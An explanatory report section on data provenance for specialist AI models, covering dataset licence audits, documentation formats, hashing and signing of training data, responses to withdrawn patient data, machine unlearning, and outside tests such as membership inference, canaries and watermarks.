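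### Keeping test data apart and marking synthetic data

The developer should set test data aside before development begins, and split the data by patient, hospital or court case instead of by individual record. Otherwise one note about a patient may end up in the development data and another in the test data. Moll and colleagues assigned patients to separate groups in advance and excluded the ten used for development from their results.

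Before they selected documents or generated synthetic text, Chen and colleagues used a 13-word match, like the one described earlier, to remove documents that overlapped with test questions. The order matters because a rephrased test question may no longer share a long run of words with the original. The generator may still have learned the question during its own training. A much higher score on public tests than on new, private ones is a warning sign.

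The developer should mark every synthetic example with its prompt, its source document, and the name and version of the model that wrote it. Without the model's name, the developer cannot find the affected examples when someone discovers a fault in that model.

Recent evidence suggests that synthetic data can improve specialist models but can also introduce new faults. The Brazilian model described earlier became more accurate after training on generated text, but also more likely to agree. In the Thomson Reuters project, about a third of the text for continued pretraining was synthetic, mostly rewritten versions of the company's documents. The finished model averaged 78.4% on legal tests, against 73.3% for the model it started from. Other training contributed to this substantial gain, and the published scores do not isolate the effect of the synthetic text.

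Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data contains invented facts, and they plan to reduce these in the next version. Their human reviewers assessed which models were fit to generate text but did not check each document. The synthetic third of the project's 200 billion tokens is about 67 billion tokens, or roughly 130 million documents of 500 tokens each, so checking them all would hardly have been feasible. If only one in 10,000 contained a false statement, the model would still have trained on about 13,000 such documents.

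For a later stage of training, the team took passages written by legal and other professionals and generated questions that each passage answered. This method is easier to defend because each answer can be traced to a passage that an expert wrote, even though no expert supervised the generation. If a court later overrules a case in one of these passages, the developer can find every example that depends on it.

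The invented company has only 100,000 synthetic examples, so it can check much more. Software can compare every dose and citation with the source, and clinicians can read all the examples about high-risk drugs. VDE advises checking synthetic data for quality, bias and representativeness, as with real data. The company should also train a version of the assistant without the synthetic examples and compare both versions on real cases. It should separately measure how often each version agrees with a doctor who is wrong.

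### What the standards measure and what they leave to judgement

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 covers the basic concepts. Part 2 provides a model of data quality, ways to measure it and guidance on reporting the results, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-2* (2024). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics (ISO/IEC, 2024). Part 4 offers a framework for the process, and Part 5 is for the governing bodies that oversee the work (ISO/IEC, 2025).

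A company can therefore follow Part 3 and still choose its own limit for labelling errors. Part 2 helps it calculate the error rate, but only someone who knows the intended use can decide whether 2% is acceptable. CEN made Part 2 a European standard in May 2025, as *EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2025* (2025), but that alone does not give a company the AI Act's presumption of conformity.

STANDING Together deals more directly with patients. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. The recommendations are voluntary, and Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist. A developer that cannot meet a recommendation should explain why and treat the gap as a possible source of harm. The recommendations suit the invented company's patient cases much better than its journals and guidelines.

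The table separates what a developer can count from what it must decide, for the main subjects of the two sets of guidance.

| Subject | Mainly from | What the developer can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Shares of missing, duplicate and incorrect entries | How many errors the intended use can tolerate |
| Management and oversight | ISO/IEC 5259-3 and 5259-5 | Whether checks took place on time and who approved them | Whether the process is good enough for the risk |
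| Origin, consent and licence | STANDING Together | Share of items with a recorded source and permission | Whether the permission covers training |
| Groups of patients | STANDING Together | Each group's share of the data, and the share marked "unknown" | Which groups matter and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Changes over time | STANDING Together | Dates of collection and changes in the figures | Whether older cases still reflect current practice |

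A developer can defend its judgements more easily if it writes down its limits before it measures anything. Suppose it decides that ethnicity may be unknown for at most 10% of its test cases, then finds that it is unknown for 18%. It must collect more information or explain why it went ahead. If it had counted first, it could have set the limit at 20%.

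## Recording where data came from and tying the record to the model

A developer needs a record describing each dataset to prove, years later, that it chose and cleaned its data well. It also needs a way to show that the record belongs to the data and the model now in use. Much public data comes without a reliable description.

### What audits of public datasets found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, traces public datasets back to their creators. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers often look for such data, listed no licence for about 70% of them. The team searched papers and repositories by hand and cut that share to 31%.

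A wrong licence label can do more harm than a missing one, because it gives the developer no reason to look further. The label was too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, depending on the site listing them. Hugging Face listed 113 of 352 non-commercial datasets as open to commercial use. Contributors had often applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the initiative's larger audit, covered 3,916 datasets. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, was in datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use. The second figure probably overstates the problem, since one restricted source is enough to count a whole dataset. In addition, many of the restrictions are clauses from OpenAI and other companies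 against training competing models. Lawyers dispute whether such a clause binds someone who merely downloaded the dataset. A developer should still know that the clause exists, and could not learn this from the dataset's own licence.

Newer figures are no better. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,015 Hugging Face datasets labelled with one of three permissive licences. These licences allow almost any use, but anyone who passes on the material must include the licence text. The text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Most of the creators presumably meant to allow reuse, so they seem unlikely to sue, but a developer that relies on the label has weak evidence of its rights.

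Tracing a model back to its data is harder still, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026).

A developer that uses a public dataset should repeat the search Mahari and colleagues made. It should find the licence the creators gave to the data itself, check the terms of each source, and follow the strictest terms if they conflict. It should also save the full text of those terms with the data, because the websites may change.

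### Formats for describing a dataset

A datasheet is a document that answers a fixed set of questions about why and how people made a dataset, what it contains, how they processed it, and how others may use, share and maintain it. Datasheets suit human readers, but Mahari and colleagues point out that hundreds of them are hard to combine into one account, so they propose short structured cards that software can search and join.

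The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards for businesses that buy and exchange data. Its *Data and Trust Alliance Release* (2023) lists eight subjects: source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Version 1.0.0 turned these into 22 fields, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from an independent demonstration of the standards. IBM tested the standards in its process for clearing data for use. The standards body OASIS Open has since set up a committee to develop them further, with chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft.

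Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. As *Croissant Baker* (2026) explains, a Croissant file holds general facts such as the dataset's name, licence and creators, a list of the data files, the structure of the records inside them, and the division into training, validation and test data. Training programs can load a dataset directly from this description. A responsible AI extension adds fields for matters such as labelling and bias. The rules on patient data often forbid uploading it to a website that would generate the description, and *Croissant Baker* presents software meant for such data.

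W3C's PROV model describes events using three basic elements: entities (such as files), activities (such as a cleaning run) and agents (people, organisations or software). A developer could use PROV to record that a cleaning run used a downloaded guideline and generated a text file, and that a named engineer was responsible. Someone can follow these links back from a model to its sources. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes software that writes such records during training with few changes to the developer's code.

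A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Software companies already use these lists to find, for example, which of their programs contain a faulty component. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for models and datasets. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) checked SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 against a list of security needs. SPDX covered identity, licensing and test results well, while CycloneDX still dealt mainly with software components. Neither had a proper way to record adapters, the small add-ons that developers often produce when fine-tuning a model.

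The table compares the formats against Article 10 and the FDA's draft guidance. "Yes" means the format has a field or question for the subject, and "partly" means the information fits only under a broader heading. The Croissant column includes the responsible AI extension.

| Subject, and who asks | Datasheet | Data & Trust Alliance | Croissant | PROV | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
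| Source and collection (both) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Original purpose of personal data (Article 10) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Cleaning and preparation (both) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Labellers' expertise and disagreements (FDA) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Known biases (both) | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Assumptions, and whether the data is sufficient (Article 10) | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
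| Version of the dataset (FDA) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separation of training and test data (FDA) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Licence (neither) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No format covers everything. Coverage is weakest in the row that calls for judgement, where a developer has to argue in prose that its guidelines reflect good practice in the hospitals it sells to. The invented clinical company could reasonably use Croissant to describe each dataset, PROV to record each step, and an SPDX bill of materials to list the parts of the finished product. It would still need a written report to meet Article 10's requirements on assumptions and gaps.

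A standard format also doesn't ensure that developers fill it in. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 models from their public pages. Every bill contained all the required fields, but the average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and only 39% of the bills named any dataset. The models all had more than 100 downloads, which may explain why that share is higher than the 7.1% for Hugging Face as a whole. A customer who asks only for "a valid bill of materials" may receive one that contains nothing about the training data.

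### Fingerprinting the data

A datasheet can easily stop matching the data it describes. Someone may correct a file and forget to update the datasheet, or attach last year's datasheet to this year's data. Cryptographic hashing links a datasheet to the exact version of the data it describes.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

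A developer can use a Merkle tree to detect that a dataset has changed and to find where. The developer hashes every document separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains. That last hash, called the root, represents the whole dataset. Hashing the dataset as a single file would show only that something had changed.

This example uses two-digit hashes to keep the arithmetic simple. A guideline on blood thinners has the hash 41, a drug safety alert has 27, a journal article has 85 and a training example has 63. We combine each pair by multiplying the left number by 3 and the right by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 3 × 41 + 7 × 27 = 312, which becomes 12. The second gives 3 × 85 + 7 × 63 = 696, which becomes 96. Combining 12 and 96 the same way gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 96 = 708, so the root is 08.

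Now somebody changes a dose in the safety alert from 5 mg to 50 mg, and its hash changes from 27 to 58.

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 41, 27, 85, 63 | 41, **58**, 85, 63 |
| Pairs | 12, 96 | **29**, 96 |
| Root | 08 | **59** |

A checker who kept only the root can tell that the dataset has changed. With the rest of the old tree, the checker can find the change by working down from the root. In this example, the second pair still matches, so the change is in the first pair, and the guideline in that pair still matches, so the safety alert must have changed. For the 60,000 documents in the invented company's retrieval library, the search takes 16 steps.

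The developer can also use the tree to prove that one document belongs to a dataset without revealing the others. For the journal article, the developer gives the checker the article and two numbers, 63 and 12. The checker calculates 96 from 85 and 63, then 08 from 12 and 96, and compares the result with the root. For the full library, the proof would need 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. A proof using the two-digit numbers in this example would be easy to forge because there are only 100 possible values, whereas SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶.

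The developer has to decide what each hash covers. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), each hash covers a sample's identifier and label as well as its files, so changing a label from "safe" to "unsafe" changes the root even if the files stay the same. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if the root does not match.

An outsider who suspects what a short patient record contains could hash a guess and compare the result with the recorded hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) also uses this method to commit to data without revealing it.

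### Signing the root and logging each run

A root doesn't protect the data if someone who changes the data can also replace the root, so the developer signs the root with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the root or the signed description has changed since signing.

A developer that controls its own key could still backdate a new record. A public log helps prevent this. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a free signing service that gives the signer a short-lived certificate tied to a verified identity. The signature then goes into a public log, where the company can notice if a rogue employee signs something in its name.

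Companies have mostly applied these methods to finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list. The release can include datasets, but fields for the sources of training data were still only planned. The hypothetical developer can therefore use a valid signature to confirm who published a downloaded foundation model and that its files are intact, but not to learn anything about the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on.

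Linking data to a model requires one more record for each training run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes the essential items: the root of the dataset and the hashes of the starting model, a file describing the run, and the finished model. Because the finished model from one run is the starting model for the next, the records form a chain. Anyone who has the model can hash it, find the record of the run that produced it, and trace the chain back to the data.

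The developer has to make these entries while building the model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that a company can in principle recover a lost build log for ordinary software by rebuilding it, but that training a model involves too much random variation for this to work. If nobody recorded which version of the training examples went into a model, the developer may never find out.

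### Systems that record a whole pipeline

People forget to make log entries, so several recent systems make them automatically. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained DeepSeek's V4 models, writes a record at each of five stages, from continued pretraining to the final tests. It keeps one copy in a central register and another beside the files, so the record stays with the model.

Automatic records are more convincing when the developer cannot edit them. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs the pipeline inside a protected area of the processor, isolated from the computer's operator. Software there hashes everything that enters and leaves each stage and signs the result. Each signed record includes the hashes of the earlier ones. In preliminary tests, this added less than 8% to training time. However, the test models were much smaller than a modern assistant, and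 support for protecting work on graphics chips, which do most AI training, was still limited.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by having a neutral platform do the training. The developer submits data, a model and settings, and the platform returns the trained model with a signed CycloneDX bill of materials. Making the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Developers cannot run their own code, however, and the prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks, so it could not yet train the invented assistant.

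Liu and Sharma's method, which also checks that the declared data produced the model, has a higher overhead of up to 19% in time and 11% in memory. Hashing alone takes little computation by comparison. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and that its software for graphics chips is up to 269 times as fast. Computing overhead is therefore a poor excuse for a developer to keep no hashes or signed logs, though it may still be a fair reason to postpone stronger proofs.

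Developers can also use these records to decide whether to release a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate that checks a model's signatures and provenance before release, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. The invented company could use such a gate to stop any model whose log entry lacks a dataset root.

### What a signature does not prove

A signature proves that a record has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the record was true or complete when signed.

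If an employee copies 300 journal articles without permission, enters them as "licensed" and signs the dataset, every hash will match and every signature will pass. The checks will also pass if the employee leaves the articles off the list and trains on them anyway. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its hashes and trees protect the record but don't prove that the training took place as described. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that their platform would accept poisoned data in a valid format and sign for it.

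Of the five claims that provenance can cover, hashing and signing therefore support integrity very well and the others only indirectly. They can strengthen a claim about origin if the source also signs its data. If NICE signed its guidelines, a developer could show that its copy was authentic without asking anyone to trust the developer. Gan and Ghodsi designed their system so that it can check a training set assembled from several providers against each provider's signature. Few publishers of guidelines or judgments offer such signatures, so for now the developer must usually vouch for its own downloads.

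A signature also makes it riskier to falsify a record. An employee who signs a list under their own name cannot easily deny signing it, and the company cannot quietly rewrite the list after a complaint.

### When a hospital withdraws 500 patient files

A withdrawal of permission tests whether a record is good enough to act on. Suppose a hospital gave the invented company 500 de-identified patient files, and clinicians used them to write some of the 40,000 training examples. The hospital then withdraws its permission. The company starts from the hashes of the 500 files and follows the links forward to the training examples written from them.

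| Item | What the log shows | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' examples, version 4 | 1,200 of 40,000 based on the files | Yes |
| Synthetic examples, version 2 | 3,000 of 100,000 generated from those 1,200 | Yes |
| Model A | Foundation model plus journals and guidelines | No |
| Model B, now on sale | Model A plus both sets of examples | Yes |
| Retrieval library | Published documents only | No |
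| Test set | Cases from other hospitals | No |

Without these links, the company would have to search its data for text resembling the files. It would probably find direct quotations but miss many of the 3,000 synthetic examples, because another model had reworded them.

The company can easily delete the files and the 4,200 examples, but it also has to update the fingerprints of its datasets. In a Merkle tree, it recalculates only the branches above the deleted items. Gan and Ghodsi use a different kind of hash for datasets, from which a developer can subtract the deleted records. The old roots should stay in the log because they show what Model B was trained on. If the company added a secret number to each file before hashing, it can delete that number along with the file, so that nobody can test a guess at the file's contents against the old hash.

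Model B is the harder problem, because it may have memorised details from the files. The company can either retrain the model without the files or try to remove what it learned from them. What the company must do depends on its contract with the hospital and on data protection law. Regulators have sometimes demanded the strictest remedy, which is deletion. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had built with users' photos.

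Retraining costs little if the company kept Model A, because it can repeat the fine-tuning with the remaining 135,800 examples, or about 68 million tokens. Based on the estimate used earlier for OLMo 3, each pass through the data for a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 19 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, or $50. If the files had entered during continued pretraining, the company would have to repeat that stage too, for about $1,450 in total. If they had been in the foundation model's pretraining text, retraining would cost roughly $10.5 million, and only the model maker could do it.

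The company would spend more on testing than on computing. Clinicians would need 250 hours to grade the answers to the 3,000 test cases at five minutes each. A developer should therefore save a copy of the model before each training stage that uses data that could be withdrawn, and include retraining after a withdrawal in the change control plan it gives the FDA.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen the withdrawn data, without retraining it from the start. A common method reverses the usual training step to make the model less likely to produce the withdrawn text, while further training on other text protects its remaining abilities. According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), retraining remains the gold standard, but it costs too much for large models, so researchers turn to approximate methods. The paper also notes that later analysis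 found traces of the Harry Potter books in a model after an attempt to remove them.

Unlearning has also done poorly in other tests. *MUSE* (2024) compared eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the removed text or answer questions about it, but only one avoided serious leaks about whether that text had been in the training data. Many of the methods also made the model worse at other tasks. They handled repeated removal requests poorly, which would matter to a company that expects more than one hospital to withdraw its data.

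Forgotten material can also return. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested the effect of compression, which developers routinely use to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the model retained about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a little further fine-tuning could restore the original behaviour, which suggests that the methods had suppressed the information without erasing it. Researchers have since designed methods to withstand later fine-tuning. But *Position* (2026) argues that the field overuses the word "unlearning" for language models, and on this evidence the criticism is fair.

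Unlearning is also difficult to prove. Thudi and colleagues showed that different training data can produce almost the same model, so nobody can establish from the weights alone that a particular file has left no influence. The best evidence is a record of the procedure. If the company retrains from Model A, it can give the hospital a signed log entry with a new dataset root and let an auditor confirm that the 4,200 examples are missing. This evidence depends on the log being complete, but it is much stronger than a report that the model no longer answers certain questions.

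Retraining is clearly the better choice for this company. If withdrawing Model B at once would leave doctors without a tool they rely on, the company might use unlearning for the few weeks until the new model passes its tests. It must then replace every copy of Model B, including any that customers run on their own computers, so its records need to show who received which version. If the hospital also asks whether the foundation model was trained on the files, the company can only forward the question to that model's maker.

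## Testing a provenance claim from outside

The hospital that withdrew its 500 patient files may not want to take a model maker's word about whether those files went into a foundation model. Outsiders such as a hospital, a publisher or a regulator can run their own tests, but what they can establish depends on their access. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need the probability the model assigns to each token, a copy of the training text, or evidence gathered during training.

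### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed the basic version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, using hospital discharge records among other data. They trained a second model to recognise how the model being tested behaves differently on records it was trained on than on other records.

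Training a language model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to that text, so examiners usually test for this. The examiner averages the model's probabilities over the text and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. But a standard consent form will score higher than an unusual case report even if neither was in the training data, because it is easier to predict. Stronger tests therefore subtract the score the text gets from a reference model, which is a similar model trained without the text.

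Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note that several earlier studies reached about 0.8 on large language models. Those studies compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts published later. The later texts mention new events and differ in topic and style, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting any trace of training. Das and colleagues beat the reported results on several of these benchmarks with simple classifiers that did not use the model at all, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*.

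Hayes and colleagues then tested the method under much more favorable conditions, training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters so that they could use 128 reference models in each test. When a model was trained on its data only once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. One small model's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it was trained twice on half as much data.

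Banaei and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training with 7,814 extra documents, each chosen by coin flip from a pair of similar ones. Their reference was the original model, which had trained on the same data in the same order, without those documents. No real examiner would have such a good reference. Even so, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the main test detected only 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. A refined version detected 8.8%. Examiners of closed models usually have no reference, and without one, no test detected more than 1.6%.

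Some texts are easier to detect. The main test detected 52% of short posts from question-and-answer sites when they were given a separate threshold. It also detected 79% of scientific papers that the model had trained on eight times, though only about 100 pairs were tested. Developers often train on their fine-tuning examples several times, so an examiner is more likely to detect those than pretraining text.

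Suppose an examiner's test detects 5% of used texts and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones, and the model maker trained on 10% of the texts under examination. Of 1,000 texts, 100 were in the training data, and the test flags 5 of them. It also flags 9 of the other 900. The chance that a flagged text was in the training data is therefore:

5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36%

A flag raises the chance that a text was in the training data from 10% to 36%, which justifies asking the model maker about it but not accusing them. If the test doesn't flag the text, the chance is still 9.6%, so a negative result is very weak evidence that the text wasn't used.

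Collections are much easier to test than single documents because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. An examiner would need 87 pairs if the reference were an earlier published version of the same model. The hospital could run such a test if it had drawn its 500 files at random from 1,000 similar ones and kept the rest private. If it had picked the 500 most interesting cases, the two groups would differ from the start.

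### The missing false-positive rate

The calculation above assumes a false-positive rate of 1%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance that a flagged text was in the training data would fall from 36% to 16%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a large commercial model.

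One objection to outside tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text is that outsiders cannot directly measure the false positive rate. A judge would need to know how often the test would flag the text if the company had not trained on it. To measure that directly, an examiner would have to retrain the model without the text, probably many times. Outsiders do not have the rest of the data or the training method, and could not afford the computing.

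Zhang and colleagues reject three substitutes that researchers have tried. One is to measure the rate on texts published after the training data ended, which brings back the differences in date. Another is to compare texts from just before and just after that cut-off. This works only for a narrow window, and if the model maker collected the source in question a year earlier, none of the texts in the window were in the training data.

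The third substitute is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. This comparison can mislead, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Even if the author had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list, a model trained only on reviews and fan pages would assign the published book a higher probability than a version about "Leo Osborne". Clinical guidelines raise the same problem, because hospitals copy their recommendations into leaflets and local protocols.

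Related texts also cause other errors. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined an auditor presenting such a test in court. The tests they studied frequently flagged unused samples that closely resembled a used one, so the accused company could cite those errors to discredit the auditor. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the model also assigned higher probability to papers it had never trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. This increase was nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. A model could therefore appear to have been trained on one cardiology guideline because its developer had used a similar one.

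The idea of a text being "in" the data can also be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unused text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a paraphrase of a used text may keep its sensitive content without matching the original.

Zhang and colleagues are convincing about closed models. With an open model, an examiner who has enough money can repeat the published training method to produce a reference model for membership inference. Banaei and colleagues found that a model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good a reference as the ideal one. But an examiner who has the full training data can search it for the text, and so has little need for membership inference in the case where it works best.

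### Canaries, watermarks and extracted passages

An owner who prepares data before releasing it can avoid the problem. A canary is a random string placed in a document so that its owner can later test for it. Suppose a guideline publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lottery and hides it in the code of a web page. When a new model appears, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability that the model assigns to them. If the model maker never used the page, the chosen string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it comes in the top ten is 1%. In general, for N strings and a rule that counts the top k as a match:

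false-positive rate ≤ k / N

The publisher needs no reference model and no knowledge of the other training data. Zhang and colleagues require that the choice of string be truly random and that the string be meaningless, so that it does not influence what anyone else writes. The publisher should also be able to prove which string it chose, for example by publishing a hash of the choice in advance.

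The test can easily fail to detect that a model was trained on the publisher's text. The model maker's cleaning software may delete the hidden text, and Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that text appearing only once has little effect on the model. The publisher also needs token probabilities, which the model maker may refuse to provide.

A watermark spreads the signal through the wording instead. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the owner slightly favours the green ones when generating or rewording a text. A model trained on that text then tends to favour them too. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage that should contain about nine green tokens by chance has 28, which has a less than one in ten trillion chance of happening without a watermark.

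*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a related method in which the owner makes several watermarked rewordings of a text, publishes one, and tests whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the private ones. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) developed a test that doesn't need the model's probabilities. They edited texts so that randomly chosen pairs of words appeared together more often, then looked for those pairs in the model's answers. Across four models and three datasets, they detected the mark at the 1% significance level after fine-tuning, even when the marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. A single journal would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus, so the result is more useful for checking developers who fine-tune models than the companies that pretrain them.

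Rewording is risky in medicine and law, where "may" and "should" mean different things. A guideline body would do better to use canaries, or to watermark only its commentary. Both methods suit organisations that are about to release material, such as publishers, hospitals that share records, and teams that publish test questions, but they don't help with the 15 trillion tokens that the maker of the invented clinical company's foundation model has already collected. The clinical company could also use canaries to check its model maker's promise not to train on customers' prompts, by putting random strings in some of its prompts and looking for them in the next version of the model.

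Owners who did not mark their text can try to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, the one other method that Zhang and colleagues consider sound. The passage should be at least two or three sentences long and hard to guess, and the prompt should be short or unrelated to it. A model that had not trained on the passage would be very unlikely to produce it. However, the model may have trained on a copy, such as a guideline that its developer collected from a hospital's website rather than the publisher's.

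### Tracing an answer to its sources

When the training text is public, an examiner can look up where an answer might have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ai2 tool mentioned earlier, which does this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps. The software splits the answer into tokens and, starting from each word, finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training text. It then adjusts the runs so that none starts or ends partway through a word, and drops any run that lies inside a longer one.

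The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so about 43 comparisons are enough for 6 trillion tokens.

A match shows that the words are in the training text, but not that they caused the answer. In one example, a short biography of the singer Celine Dion yielded matches such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Many biographies could contain that phrase, and the model could have produced it after training on all of them or on differently worded ones. The same is true of "5 mg twice daily" in a clinical answer. If the assistant also has a retrieval library, the phrase may have come from a document it retrieved.

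The software can also miss the real source, because it looks for exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the software scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source. It would probably have similar trouble tracing a paraphrased guideline.

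Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how the model's answer would change if its maker had left out one training document. For a model trained on n documents, leaving out document z changes the loss on answer a (a measure of how unlikely the model finds that answer) by approximately:

(1/n) · gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here gₐ and g_z are the gradients for the answer and the document, which measure how small changes to the model's weights would affect the loss on each. H measures the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions after correcting for this curvature, leaving the document out of training makes the answer less likely.

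For a model with 50 billion weights, the matrix H would have 2.5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports that a team at Anthropic did this for models of that size in 2023, but that calculating each example's influence separately still takes too much computation for large-scale pretraining.

The most influential training documents are often not the ones an examiner would expect. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that these documents are relevant on average but do not always have the property under study. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes earlier evidence that the most influential documents do not always state the fact in question, although the gap between influence and stating the fact narrows in larger models. A general page on dosing tables might contribute more to a model's correct answer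 about a dose than the page that states that dose.

Checking an influence estimate properly means retraining the model without the document. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, this took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly $14,000 at the $2.50 an hour used earlier. The same experiment on a retrieval library costs almost nothing, because the examiner can remove a guideline, ask the question again and see whether the dose changes.

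### Checking the training run

The methods so far start from a finished model. A company that cooperates can provide evidence from the training run itself, as in the protocol by Choi and colleagues described earlier. The protocol fixes the order of the data in advance, because the examiner's tests and re-runs would prove little if the company could invent a matching history afterwards.

Before training, the company hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The examiner later recalculates the seed and checks that the company used it. If the company alters even one character of the data, the seed changes, and the new data order will not match the saved copies of the model.

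To test whether the model trained on a declared document, the examiner uses a simple measure of memorization. For document d and saved model W:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The memorization score, M, should jump at the first saved copy after the model trains on the document. Checking 1% of the documents adds about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training, not counting any re-runs. Choi and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on public models with up to a billion. It detected a false history made by joining two training runs, because the later copies showed no memorization of the earlier data. It also detected when a company had skipped as little as 5% of the data it declared.

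The protocol misses small undeclared additions. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, which many assistants go through, because the data for that stage does not exist in advance. The examiner needs suitable hardware and access to confidential data and weights. To protect the data and weights, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the examiner hold only hashes, while a computer cluster that both sides trust runs the checks. The cluster would have no outside connection and no permanent storage.

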